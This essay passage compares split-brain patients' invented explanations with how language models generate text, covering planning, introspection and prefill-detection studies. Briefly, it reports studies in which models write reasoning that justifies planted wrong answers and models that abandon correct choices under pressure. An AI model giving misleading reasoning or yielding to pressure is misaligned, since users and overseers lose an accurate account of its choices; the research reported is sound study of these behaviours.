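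In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. A split-brain patient can name a picture flashed on the right but typically not one flashed on the left, though he can often point to a matching picture with his left hand. The same is true of touch. The psychologist Michael Miller gives an example in Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*. With his eyes closed, a patient can name a comb in his right hand but not in his left. When told to use the object in his left hand, he runs it through his hair.

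### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known trial in 1978. The patient was a boy they called P.S., whose surgeon had cut his corpus callosum completely in January 1976. The trial went as follows:

1. The experimenters flashed a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, so the claw reached only P.S.'s left hemisphere and the snow only his right.
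2. They showed him a set of picture cards, which both hemispheres could see, and asked him to point to the ones that went with what he had seen.
3. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel.
4. They asked him why.
5. He said that was simple. The claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

He had almost certainly pointed to the shovel because of the snow. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out that he could have said he didn't know.

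Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations for whatever a person does, including actions that the left hemisphere did not start. In another test with P.S., the experimenters flashed the words "stand up" on the left. He stood up and, when they asked why, said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." To explain this, LeDoux and Gazzaniga drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that a mismatch between what people expect and what happens is stressful. A patient who doesn't know why he is standing could relieve that stress by coming up with a reason.

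The claw and shovel example comes from a single trial with a single patient. LeDoux and colleagues write that P.S. routinely explained himself in this way, but they don't give the number of trials or say how often he admitted to having no idea. Gazzaniga has described similar answers in other tests, but fewer than a dozen patients took part in most of the classic research.

P.S. was also unusual because his right hemisphere could handle far more language than that of any other split-brain patient then known. He had severe convulsions at about age two, with seizures starting on the left side of his brain. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) warned that his case showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does.

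### From one patient to everyone

Gazzaniga thinks the interpreter is at work in all of us. "We're constantly explaining ourselves to ourselves," he says in BrainFacts' *Splitting the Human Brain In Two*. That could be true even if most of the explanations were correct. The after-the-fact account needs a stronger conclusion, and the argument for it runs like this:

1. The hemisphere that produced P.S.'s speech had no information about the snow scene, which was why he pointed to the shovel.
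2. He gave a reason anyway, and gave it sincerely.
3. Healthy people explain their actions by the same process.
4. So healthy people's reasons are invented too.

### How divided the patients are

The argument's first step requires that P.S. had no access to the snow scene when he spoke. On the classic view he had none, because a split-brain patient can respond to things on the left only with the left hand, and to things on the right only with the right hand or in speech. But as Oxford University Press (2017) explains on its blog, earlier researchers had relied on qualitative observations, which can't distinguish a complete division from a strong tendency.

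Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients in *Split brain* (2017). As expected, the patients couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could tell when something appeared anywhere in view, and they located and identified it much better than chance, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. The researchers concluded that split-brain surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

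Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, read the same data differently. On their reading, information about where a picture was had crossed between the hemispheres, but information about what it showed had not. They still hold that there are two separate streams of consciousness and offer three ways in which these could look like one:

- Either hemisphere can control either hand in simple pointing.
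- Connections deep in the brain, which the surgeon leaves intact, may carry rough information about location.
- One hemisphere may pick up cues from the other, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face, which they call cross-cueing.

Their best example of cueing is a patient, L.B., who could say which digit from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left, but took longer for larger digits. He admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, doubt that cueing explains their results, because they think cueing can carry only about one bit of information. Picking one digit out of eight takes three bits (author's calculation), so whatever L.B. was using could carry more than one bit, given time. But the two patients in the 2017 study may not have done anything similar.

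In *Split-Brain*, a joint review, De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) from both camps, including Pinto and Volz, agree that perception in these patients is largely split, that responding is often unified, and that the evidence can't settle whether there are one or two conscious minds. The dispute was still open in March 2026, when both sides spoke at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). De Haan defended the 2017 findings. Miller reported that new patients in Germany had shown no sign of unified control in a version of the same task, done while a camera tracked their eyes.

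Which side is right may not matter much for P.S.'s explanation of the shovel. The 1977 tests found that he couldn't name words flashed on his left, and nobody suggests that he could have named the snow. But if he had two streams of consciousness, the one that spoke had never included the snow, whereas if he had one, he may have been conscious of the snow but unable to put it into words. De Haan and colleagues suggest that when earlier patients said they had seen "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what they saw. If that was also true of P.S., he could have given a better answer, that he had seen something else as well.

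### Giving a reason and admitting ignorance

Split-brain patients don't always invent reasons. A psychology textbook (Macmillan Learning, 2024) describes patients who couldn't name a picture of a spoon shown on their left but picked out a spoon by touch with their left hand. When told this was correct, a patient might ask how that was possible "when I don't know what I saw".

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a German patient, TJ, who insisted that she felt nothing when they put an object in her left hand. But when she tried to copy patterns of coloured blocks with her right hand, and couldn't even arrange them in a square, she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then completed five of six patterns with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that her explanation may have come from the interpreter,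 though they call it an anecdote. Her explanation was also a sensible guess, since she suddenly couldn't copy a simple pattern.

P.S. also knew that the task was to match pictures, remembered a chicken claw, and could see his left hand on a shovel. "A shovel for the chicken shed" is a good answer to how the two are related, and he may have taken "why" to mean that. If he meant it as a report of what had made him point, he was confabulating, much like the people in the park who saw their own rating of 9 beside an opinion and explained why they held it.

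It is harder to explain why P.S. didn't notice that something was missing. Results from a later patient, DDC, suggest a possible reason. Pinto and colleagues flashed two shapes at him and asked whether they were the same. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance and was highly confident on 21 percent of trials. When there was one on each side, he was only guessing, but he was highly confident on 52 percent of trials and remarked that these were much easier. Pinto and colleagues think he still had the impression of seeing one complete scene, but they can't rule out that the operation had damaged his insight into his own abilities. If P.S. had a similar impression, he would have thought that the claw was all there was to see and that the shovel must have something to do with it.

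This supports the view that he was sincere, but he may also have been trying to be helpful. Researchers repeatedly asked the boy to explain himself, and he could have learned that they wanted an answer.

### What healthy speakers can reach

The third step is the weakest, because these patients may not be a good guide to the healthy brain. Myers (1984) thought they probably were, since their hemispheres were otherwise intact and surgeons had operated well after the normal division of labour between the hemispheres had developed. He acknowledged concerns about the small number of patients, their individual differences and their years of epilepsy. His defence applies less well to P.S. than to most of the others, because P.S. had early seizures and unusual language.

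Suppose that healthy people have an interpreter that works exactly as it does in P.S. If you flashed a claw and a snow scene at a healthy person, her corpus callosum would pass the snow scene to her left hemisphere, so she could name both. Asked about the shovel, she would correctly say that it was for the snow. The interpreter may make up an explanation when information is missing, but it doesn't follow that it does so when the information is available.

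Recent evidence makes the gap between P.S. and a healthy speaker look even wider. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) report brain scans of patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely and of one patient, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre at the back. In the patients with a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres had largely stopped rising and falling together. In BT it was still coordinated across the whole brain, much as in people who have had no operation.

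The researchers had expected him to keep some shared vision but lose most of the rest. According to Fernandez, they suspect that his brain rerouted communication through the remaining fibres in the six years after the operation. Other patients with a similar remnant did have some symptoms, but researchers tested at least one of them within six months of surgery.

Coordinated activity isn't the same as shared information. In the patients with a complete cut, some networks that handle sensation and movement still looked integrated, according to a later presentation to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, although the patients' behaviour showed that their hemispheres were disconnected. The tests that Bekir and colleagues ran at the bedside are therefore better evidence. They asked four blindfolded patients to name objects by touch, and to show where an experimenter had touched a finger, using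 either the same hand or the other one:

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Named object in right hand | Named object in left hand | Located touch with same hand | Located touch with other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Completely cut | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
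| LJ | Completely cut | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

The naming test is weak evidence on its own, since BT's and NR's scores differ by one object. The touch test separates BT from the others much more clearly. If a centimetre of fibres lets a man say what is in his left hand, a person with the whole bundle is in a very different position from P.S.

Even split-brain patients are seldom in that position outside the laboratory. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* notes that in most everyday situations both of their hemispheres get the same information. If P.S. had been free to look around, both of his hemispheres would have seen the snow.

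Someone who believes that most reasons are invented could point out, correctly, that healthy people can also be unaware of what caused their choices, as the shoppers were when the position of a pair of stockings swayed them. But only studies of healthy people can establish how often this happens to them, and in the study of rental homes, most people described what had guided their choices fairly accurately. P.S. is a clear case of someone who had no access to the cause and gave an explanation as readily as if he had known it.

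### Before the explanation

P.S. had a good reason for pointing to the shovel, and he could perhaps have spelled it out with his left hand. In the 1977 tests, the experimenters flashed the key word of a question on his left and let him answer with Scrabble letters. When they asked him this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", mostly with his left hand. When they asked him aloud, he said he would be a draughtsman. Nobody seems to have asked him about the shovel using the letters, but if they had, he might have spelled "snow".

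The patient made up his explanation after he pointed, so the trial is evidence about how people explain actions they have already taken. It is much weaker evidence about how people come to say what they say. The experimenters controlled what made him point, but they didn't control or record what happened between their question and his reply about the chicken shed. He may have thought of a link between shovels and chickens and then found words for it, as the message-first account has it, and the falsity of his explanation doesn't rule this out. Several replies may instead have come to mind, or the sentence may simply have come out.

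L.B.'s case comes closer to the selection account. He counted silently through the numbers and accepted one because it stood out, although as far as he could say, he hadn't seen the digit it matched. But he was counting deliberately to answer a question, and he already knew the set of possible digits. The selection account requires candidates to arise without being chosen, whereas L.B. produced his in order, starting with the lowest.

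## How next-token language models produce a sentence

Nobody could watch P.S. put together his remark about the chicken shed. Engineers designed the procedure by which a language model writes a reply, however, so they know what happens at each step, if not always why. To people who feel that their own sentences just come to them, the procedure can look familiar, and it suggests an argument:

1. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and has no preview of the rest of the sentence.
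2. People's sentences also arrive without being chosen, and people often start one without knowing how it will end.
3. So people produce sentences in much the same way as language models.

The second step is only partly true. Speakers seldom have all their words ready, but they can have a definite message before they find any words for it. The first step combines a fact about the software with a guess about how it works internally, and several research groups tested that guess in 2025 and 2026.

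### One reply, token by token

Suppose you ask a chatbot to answer your friend's dinner invitation. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

It does this for its whole vocabulary. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a figure of 151,936 tokens for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so even "giraffe" gets a tiny probability at every step. The program then draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, or simply takes the most probable one. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a marker that ends the reply. With invented probabilities, and leaving out some of the steps, it might go like this:

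| Text so far | Some probabilities for the next token | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "I" 0.50, "Sorry" 0.25, "Thanks" 0.15 | "I" |
| I | "'d" 0.40, "can't" 0.25, "wish" 0.15 | "'d" |
| I'd love to | "," 0.50, "come" 0.25, "!" 0.20 | "," |
| I'd love to, | "but" 0.90, "thanks" 0.05 | "but" |
| I'd love to, but I'm | "busy" 0.35, "swamped" 0.20, "away" 0.15 | "swamped" |

The comma matters most, because if the program had drawn the exclamation mark instead, the reply would have accepted the invitation. But if you had told the chatbot to turn your friend down kindly and blame work, the exclamation mark would have had almost no chance, since chance settles only what the text so far leaves open. Your instruction would have served as the message in Levelt's model, and the draws would have decided the wording.

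The five probabilities in the table multiply to 0.018. If the probabilities of the missing steps multiply to about 1 in 4, the chance of generating this exact sentence is about 1 in 220, which is nearly 8 bits of information (author's calculation). All of that information comes from sampling tokens, whereas choosing one of four finished sentences would supply at most 2 bits.

These draws are not selection in the sense used here, because the program doesn't compare "busy" with "swamped" for tact or truth before drawing one. They are more like the competition between words that speakers don't notice. The process has no veto, so once "swamped" is in the text, the model can only write more, perhaps taking the word back in the next sentence.

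### Picking the best of several answers

A technique called best-of-n matches the selection account much more closely. The model writes several complete replies separately, and a second program or a person scores them and keeps one.

The technique depends on how often the model produces a good reply. Suppose one in five of its replies would be both kind and honest. The chance of getting at least one such reply is 59 percent in four attempts and 97 percent in sixteen. If only one reply in a thousand is good enough, the chance in sixteen attempts is less than 2 percent (author's calculation). Jones had the same problem when a consideration occurred to her too late.

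Chatbots don't ordinarily write several replies to a message and choose among them, but people do compare whole answers during training. In the first stage, which Millière and Buckner call pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words. This makes it good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies and on answers that people have ranked, so that it favours the kind people prefer.

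Months before you asked a model for help with a friend, someone may have given a low rating to a rude reply like "Not again" during its training. The model now rarely writes such replies. It doesn't need to generate a rude reply and then reject it, because training has made other replies more likely. Practice had a similar effect on the man who learned to recall 79 digits.

### Reasoning written before the answer

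Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes where the user can't see it. On Sean Carroll's podcast in August 2026, Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, used a puzzle to explain why this helps. Julia has two sisters and a brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? A model that answers immediately is likely to say two. If it first writes that Julia is a girl with two sisters, so the family has three girls, it then computes the next token from text that includes those words, and it can arrive at three.

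Writing out intermediate steps is much more like multiplying 47 by 36 in your head than like choosing among replies. The steps change the model's answer, as deliberation changes a person's, whether or not anything in the model is conscious.

But the written steps don't always produce the answer. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify those answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same in newer models built to reason before answering. Maar and colleagues infer that a model must already have the suggested answer in some form before it writes the justification.

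The model may not have settled on an answer at the start, because whatever biased it is still in the text it is working from and could influence every step of the reasoning. Either way, the reasoning gives readers a false idea of where the answer came from. Evans and Wason's participants did much the same when they confidently explained a solution that the researchers had given them.

The researchers planted the bias, so these studies show that written reasoning can be a justification but not how often it is one. In the sisters puzzle the model has to work out the answer, while in the biased questions the text already points to one. Thinking also changes people's answers less often when they already have one.

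### Planning a word ahead

Although a language model writes one token at a time, the calculation behind a token can take later words into account. Similarly, a person who says "an accountant" must know something about how the noun begins before saying "an".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this fact to test language models. They argue that being able to read a future word from a model's internal activity isn't enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a researcher could predict its later outputs from its internal activity, but it hasn't planned anything. They require an internal representation of the later word that meets two conditions:

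- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

Suppose a model has written "The capital of Texas" and already has a representation of Austin. This could be forward planning, but it is backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to write "is". That is unlikely, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

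The researchers gave prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released in April 2025. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct. When "an" was correct, only the largest model wrote it more than 80 percent of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the other two fell in between.

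Hanna and Ameisen then looked for parts of each model's internal activity that represented the upcoming noun, such as "accountant". When they switched these parts off, models that had correctly written "an" did so less often. When they made these parts five times stronger in cases where a model had failed to write "an", it wrote "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect on "a", which a model can write by default because it is much more common.

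A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation is harder to apply to another of their tests. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the right continuation is "is 1". Some of the smaller models could do the subtraction but still produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so the number they worked out didn't affect the verb before it.

So at least one model has a preview, although in these tests it extends only a word or two.

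### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of longer planning comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. As Maar and colleagues describe it, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of possible rhymes were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it. When they inserted "green" as the planned word, the model wrote a line that ended in "green".

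The model therefore had two candidate endings active before it began the line, which is a little like the selection account. But the candidates were single words, and the model wrote towards one of them rather than choosing between finished sentences as the selection account requires.

Not all models work this way. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its representations of "habit" had no effect until just before that word. It apparently improvised the line and chose the rhyme only when it reached the end. When it wrote computer code, it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even switching from one token to the next.

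Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in their Qwen3 models either. The largest rhymed about 60 percent of the time. The rhyme typically had little influence on how it began the second line, and only near the end did it retrieve the sound it had to match from the first line. By changing the representation of that sound, the researchers got the larger models to end on a different rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models planned the rhyme but, apart from a few short phrases such as "in the night", hardly planned the words leading up to it.

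Maar and colleagues found more evidence that models plan rhymes ahead when they tested 23 models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity over lines that rhymed with "pain", did the same for lines that rhymed with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme and often the words leading up to it. After a line about a bird's wing, the intervention changed Gemma-2-9B's next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

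In another test, the models were given only the second line of each couplet, without its last word, and asked to fill in that word. Every model, including the smallest, chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Since the first line was missing, the rest of the second line must have contained information about the rhyme.

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen apparently left the first line in the model's context, so its rhyme could have determined the last word regardless of the words in between. Maar and colleagues' test removes that influence, so it is probably better at detecting a slight tendency to write towards a rhyme. Beating chance is also a weak standard, since the words of a line can make a rhyme more likely without the model having chosen a particular word.

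In a May 2026 study, Ma and Rui examined where language models store the rhyme when writing a couplet. In the largest versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B (March 2025), the new line rhymed with the other couplet up to 63 percent of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, even Llama-3.1-70B (July 2024). Those models' activity at the line break contained the rhyme, but they didn't use it there and instead kept attending to the last word of the first line.

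The 63 percent is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is large. The result also supports Hanna and Ameisen's point that information present in a model may have no effect on its output. A model that looks back for the rhyme can still write towards it, as a poet can by glancing at her first line, but it hasn't chosen an ending before it starts the line.

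Rhyming also requires more thinking ahead than most writing does. Ma and Rui used the internal activity of three models to predict what they would write in general text. Eight tokens ahead, the predictions were no better than guesses based on word frequency. A model could still have a general gist in mind, such as a refusal, without its activity identifying the eighth token. Whether models hold such intentions, and can tell when someone has changed their words, is a separate question.

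All the models in these tests date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The largest open one had 70 billion parameters, while Sripada puts leading models in the hundreds of billions or trillions. Planning generally increased with size, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well plan further ahead. But size alone isn't a reliable guide, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama behaved like much smaller models in Ma and Rui's test. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models may also plan more if, after pretraining, they learn from their own complete answers, because they then have to deal with their mistakes. In pretraining, the text always supplies the correct next token, so a model that would have written "a" before "accountant" never has to continue from that error.

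### How far the comparison goes

If models can plan, the argument that people resemble them because neither has a preview of the sentence they are producing rests on a false premise. But people and models might still be alike, because both plan a little ahead and work out the rest as they go.

The psychologist Elan Barenholtz argues most explicitly that human thought and language models are deeply alike. His *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not* (June 2025) calls human thought "likely fundamentally autoregressive", meaning that each piece of output becomes part of the input for the next. In his view, people lose track of long chains of reasoning because earlier steps fade from memory, and models pick up the same habits from human writing. His *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (May 2026) adds that we begin sentences without knowing how they will end. *How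 Do I Know What to Say Next?* (2026) points out that he doesn't think the brain is literally a language model. In replies to readers, Barenholtz also says that next-token generation can take the future into account, so the evidence of planning doesn't refute him.

Barenholtz's main argument is that language models prove next-token generation is enough to produce language, and that it would be surprising if people used a completely different method. But a method that works needn't be the one people use. An ordinary computer processor multiplies 47 by 36 in binary, whereas a person might split 36 into 30 and 6. Barenholtz also notes that people produce and understand sentences bit by bit, and that predictable words take them less effort. But in Levelt's model people also speak bit by bit, with a message guiding the words, so this evidence doesn't favour either view. When a reader asked Barenholtz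 what the human equivalent of a token was, he said he didn't know.

The unsigned essay *Memory Isn't Real* describes a relative asking the writer's opinion on the death penalty. The writer replied with a detailed argument, despite having hardly ever consciously thought about the subject. The essay concludes that the opinion didn't exist until the relative asked. That may be true of the sentences and the order of the points, but if the writer would have taken the same side a week earlier, most people would say the opinion was already there. The writer may even have had a gist such as "mostly against" in mind before speaking.

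Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that calling a model a "next-token predictor" confuses how it was trained with what it computes. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. In the same way, training on prediction shaped the model, but its internal computation may look nothing like guessing from word frequencies. Millière and Buckner call this confusion the "redescription fallacy" and add that chatbots are also trained for goals other than prediction.

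Alexander also holds that the brain learns largely by predicting what it will sense next. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) describe next-token training as a form of predictive coding, an increasingly popular theory of how the brain works. If that is right, the way models learn is a poor reason to think they differ from people. But similar training can lead to different mechanisms, so it is also little evidence that both produce sentences in the same way. Alexander allows that some of the differences between models and people might be important.

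Sripada wants to compare the mechanisms more directly. He told Carroll that models, like people, stumble over misleading sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell" and favour the first and last words in a list. His laboratory also tested a small Gemma model, trained only to predict text, on a version of the Stroop task. The model tends to continue with "red" when told that a crayon is red, but the researchers added a rule that swapped the colours. They found separate pathways for the habit and the rule. A very long rule made the model perform worse mainly when the habit and the rule conflicted, as one would expect of people.

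These similarities are real, but most of them concern understanding, memory and control rather than how a sentence begins. Their cause is uncertain. Sripada thinks people and models develop similar mechanisms because both learn to predict. But if Barenholtz is right that human limits are built into the text models learn from, a model could show some of the same effects without sharing the human mechanism.

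Carroll noted that, unlike people, models have trouble counting the letters in "strawberry". Sripada answered that models take in tokens and seldom deal with letters. Carroll then mentioned that when someone asks a model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 500 feet away, its answer is to walk, even though the car has to get there too. Sripada admitted that he had been about to give the same answer.

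People who separate language from thought can accept all of this and still doubt that a model is a good picture of a thinking person. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues distinguish knowing a language from using it to think about the world, and their review covers patients who play chess with almost no language. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that models predict from data, whereas people form theories about causes and reason from them. Their claim is about how people arrive at something new to say, and next-token generation could still be a good description of how they put it into words.

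The division between a thought and its wording may not be unique to people. In one of their tests, Hanna and Ameisen asked a model in Spanish for the sea animal with eight tentacles, which is "el pulpo". Before the model wrote "el", they found representations that responded to the English word "octopus". This may be because the model saw more English in training. The model also planned less well on this test than on any other. Still, it represented the animal before it wrote any of the Spanish words for it.

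## Whether language models know what they meant to say

If a model represents an octopus before it writes "el pulpo", it might also be able to tell when the words in its answer aren't the ones it was about to write. People are not very good at this. In the Stroop experiment, speakers believed they had said a word that they hadn't after about half of the swaps.

Researchers can swap words much more easily in a model's reply than in a person's speech. The model computes each token from the preceding text, including its own reply, so researchers can insert words into the reply and let the model continue from there. Developers call these words a prefill. A model has no moving mouth or vibrating skull, so any sign of the swap has to come from the text or the model's internal activity.

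"Know" and "meant" are used loosely here. The experiments test whether what a model writes about its own words depends on what happened inside it before those words appeared, not whether the model is conscious of anything.

### An inserted word and a planted idea

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models made by Anthropic, where he works. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its answer with a random word such as "bread". Then he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident.

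The models usually called the inserted word an accident. That alone reveals little, because anyone reading the exchange could see that "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore changed the model's internal activity without changing the text. He had recorded the pattern of activity that goes with the idea of bread, and added it while the model was processing the sentence, before the inserted word. When he asked the same question again, the model was more likely to say that it had meant "bread", and it explained why bread had come to mind. In one example the explanation was so strange that the model backed away from it, but in another the model confidently gave a plausible one.

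When Lindsey added the pattern later, while the model was reading his question about the word, it did not have the same effect. So the model's verdict depended partly on its activity before the word appeared, which can't be learned from the text of the exchange.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, and appeared only when he added the pattern at certain depths in the network. He stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable, and that models never encounter planted ideas in training or ordinary use.

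The Lund researchers could change only the result of a choice, such as the photograph or the sound of a voice. Lindsey also changed what came before the result, so none of the human studies exactly matches his experiment.

### What is stored before an answer

Because Lindsey planted the idea of bread himself, his experiment doesn't show what a model normally has prepared when it starts an answer. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected fifty answers to each. They compared the pretrained model with a version that its developers had trained further as an assistant. The assistant version wrote about far fewer topics than the pretrained one, and the researchers conclude that it settles on a topic before its first token.

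They then inserted the opening of an answer about a different topic, such as "Haggis is", and measured how uncertain the model was about the tokens that followed. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. A model's uncertainty is about 0.47 bits if it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and 1 bit if it gives both 0.5.

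The assistant version was more uncertain after "Haggis is" when the request was to think of any food than when it was to describe haggis, and the same was true for the other seven topics. The pretrained version showed the opposite pattern, as one would expect of a system that only predicts text, because the inserted words identify the food the answer is about.

A stored topic explains this difference well, but there is another possible explanation. G. and Lindsey also found that a surprising token generally makes the model less certain about the next one, so an opening that the assistant version would rarely write might raise its uncertainty even if it had stored no topic.

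Calling a stored topic a choice may also be misleading. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines telling a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, you ask for the number and it answers "7". An ordinary model's internal state follows from its fixed parameters and the text so far, so replaying the game with identical text produces the same state before your last question. Yet the model may answer "7" one time and "3" the next, because the program draws the answer at random. So the model had not picked 7 when it wrote "DONE".

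This is compatible with the food experiment. A model that nearly always writes about the same food has a strong leaning that follows from the request, and any copy of the model would have the same leaning after reading the same request. But a person who secretly picks 7 still has 7 in mind when she says "done", and nobody could work out the number from a transcript. Similarly, what you had in mind when you turned down dinner depended on how the last dinner had gone, which your friend's invitation didn't mention. A model could keep a number this way only by writing it down, for example in reasoning the user doesn't see.

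### What an answer is checked against

G. and Lindsey also told the assistant version to answer a request and then report whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. When they inserted "Haggis is" after the request to think of a food, the model usually reported the insertion.

To find out what this verdict depended on, the researchers used patching. As a model reads, the software stores intermediate results for each token, which the model uses at every later step. The researchers replaced the stored results for the request to think of a food with those for "Describe haggis". They left the answer unchanged, but the model now reported that nobody had inserted anything. They did this for the five topics in which short insertions reliably triggered a report. The probability of a report had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other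 four topics.

Patching could also produce a false alarm. Suppose the model had chosen to write about pizza and had done so without interference. If the researchers then patched in the results for "Describe haggis", the model wrongly reported that someone had inserted the start of its answer. This happened with all eight topics, though in some cases only when the patch began at a particular point.

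Patching worked even when the researchers waited until the model had finished its answer and was about to give its verdict, so the model seems to compare its answer with what it has stored only when it has to report on that answer. The comparison also appears to be separate from the rise in uncertainty. Patching in only the part of the difference that represented surprise didn't change the verdict, while patching in the rest had the full effect.

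But the patch replaced everything the model had stored about the request, not just a topic. It was then as if someone had asked for haggis and received pizza, so the model could have raised the false alarm by comparing the answer with the request. That doesn't explain why it originally objected to "Haggis is", since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". To object, the model must have used some information about what it would have written itself.

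Models can also check claims about themselves against text from earlier in the conversation. Wu, who swapped people's preferences between chatbot answers, ran a similar test on 15 models. Each model chose the better of two answers and gave its reasons, and Wu then thanked it for preferring the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 percent of the time. People had missed 91 percent of Wu's swaps, but they had to rely on memory, while the models' choices and reasons were still in the conversation.

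When Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the false claims rose from 1.5 percent to 51.7 percent. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, while six still caught nearly all the swaps. Some models had apparently been comparing the claim with their written reasons.

A model may notice that a claim is false and still accept it. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind. The median model gave in 91 percent of the time, even though many of the same models had corrected false claims when Wu didn't press them.

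In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently across seven wordings, and then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether someone had inserted any of its words, it said yes in 9 to 35 percent of these cases, depending on where the words were. It never said yes when all the text was its own. With more detailed prompting, it detected 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

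Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging the insertion in 25 percent of cases when the researchers had inserted reasoning, and in 28 percent when they had inserted an earlier answer. When they inserted the opening of its current answer, it more often identified the words as foreign but kept arguing for them. A mismatch in writing style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they changed course.

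A model that returns to its preference without objecting to the wrong words behaves much like a dinner guest who hears herself accept an invitation, says "Sorry, I mean I can't", and believes she misspoke. Both accept the wrong words as their own, yet the gist survives. But the guest has to remember what she meant, or at least still want to refuse, whereas the model can compute its preference again from the question, so for now the similarity is only in behaviour.

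### What is invented

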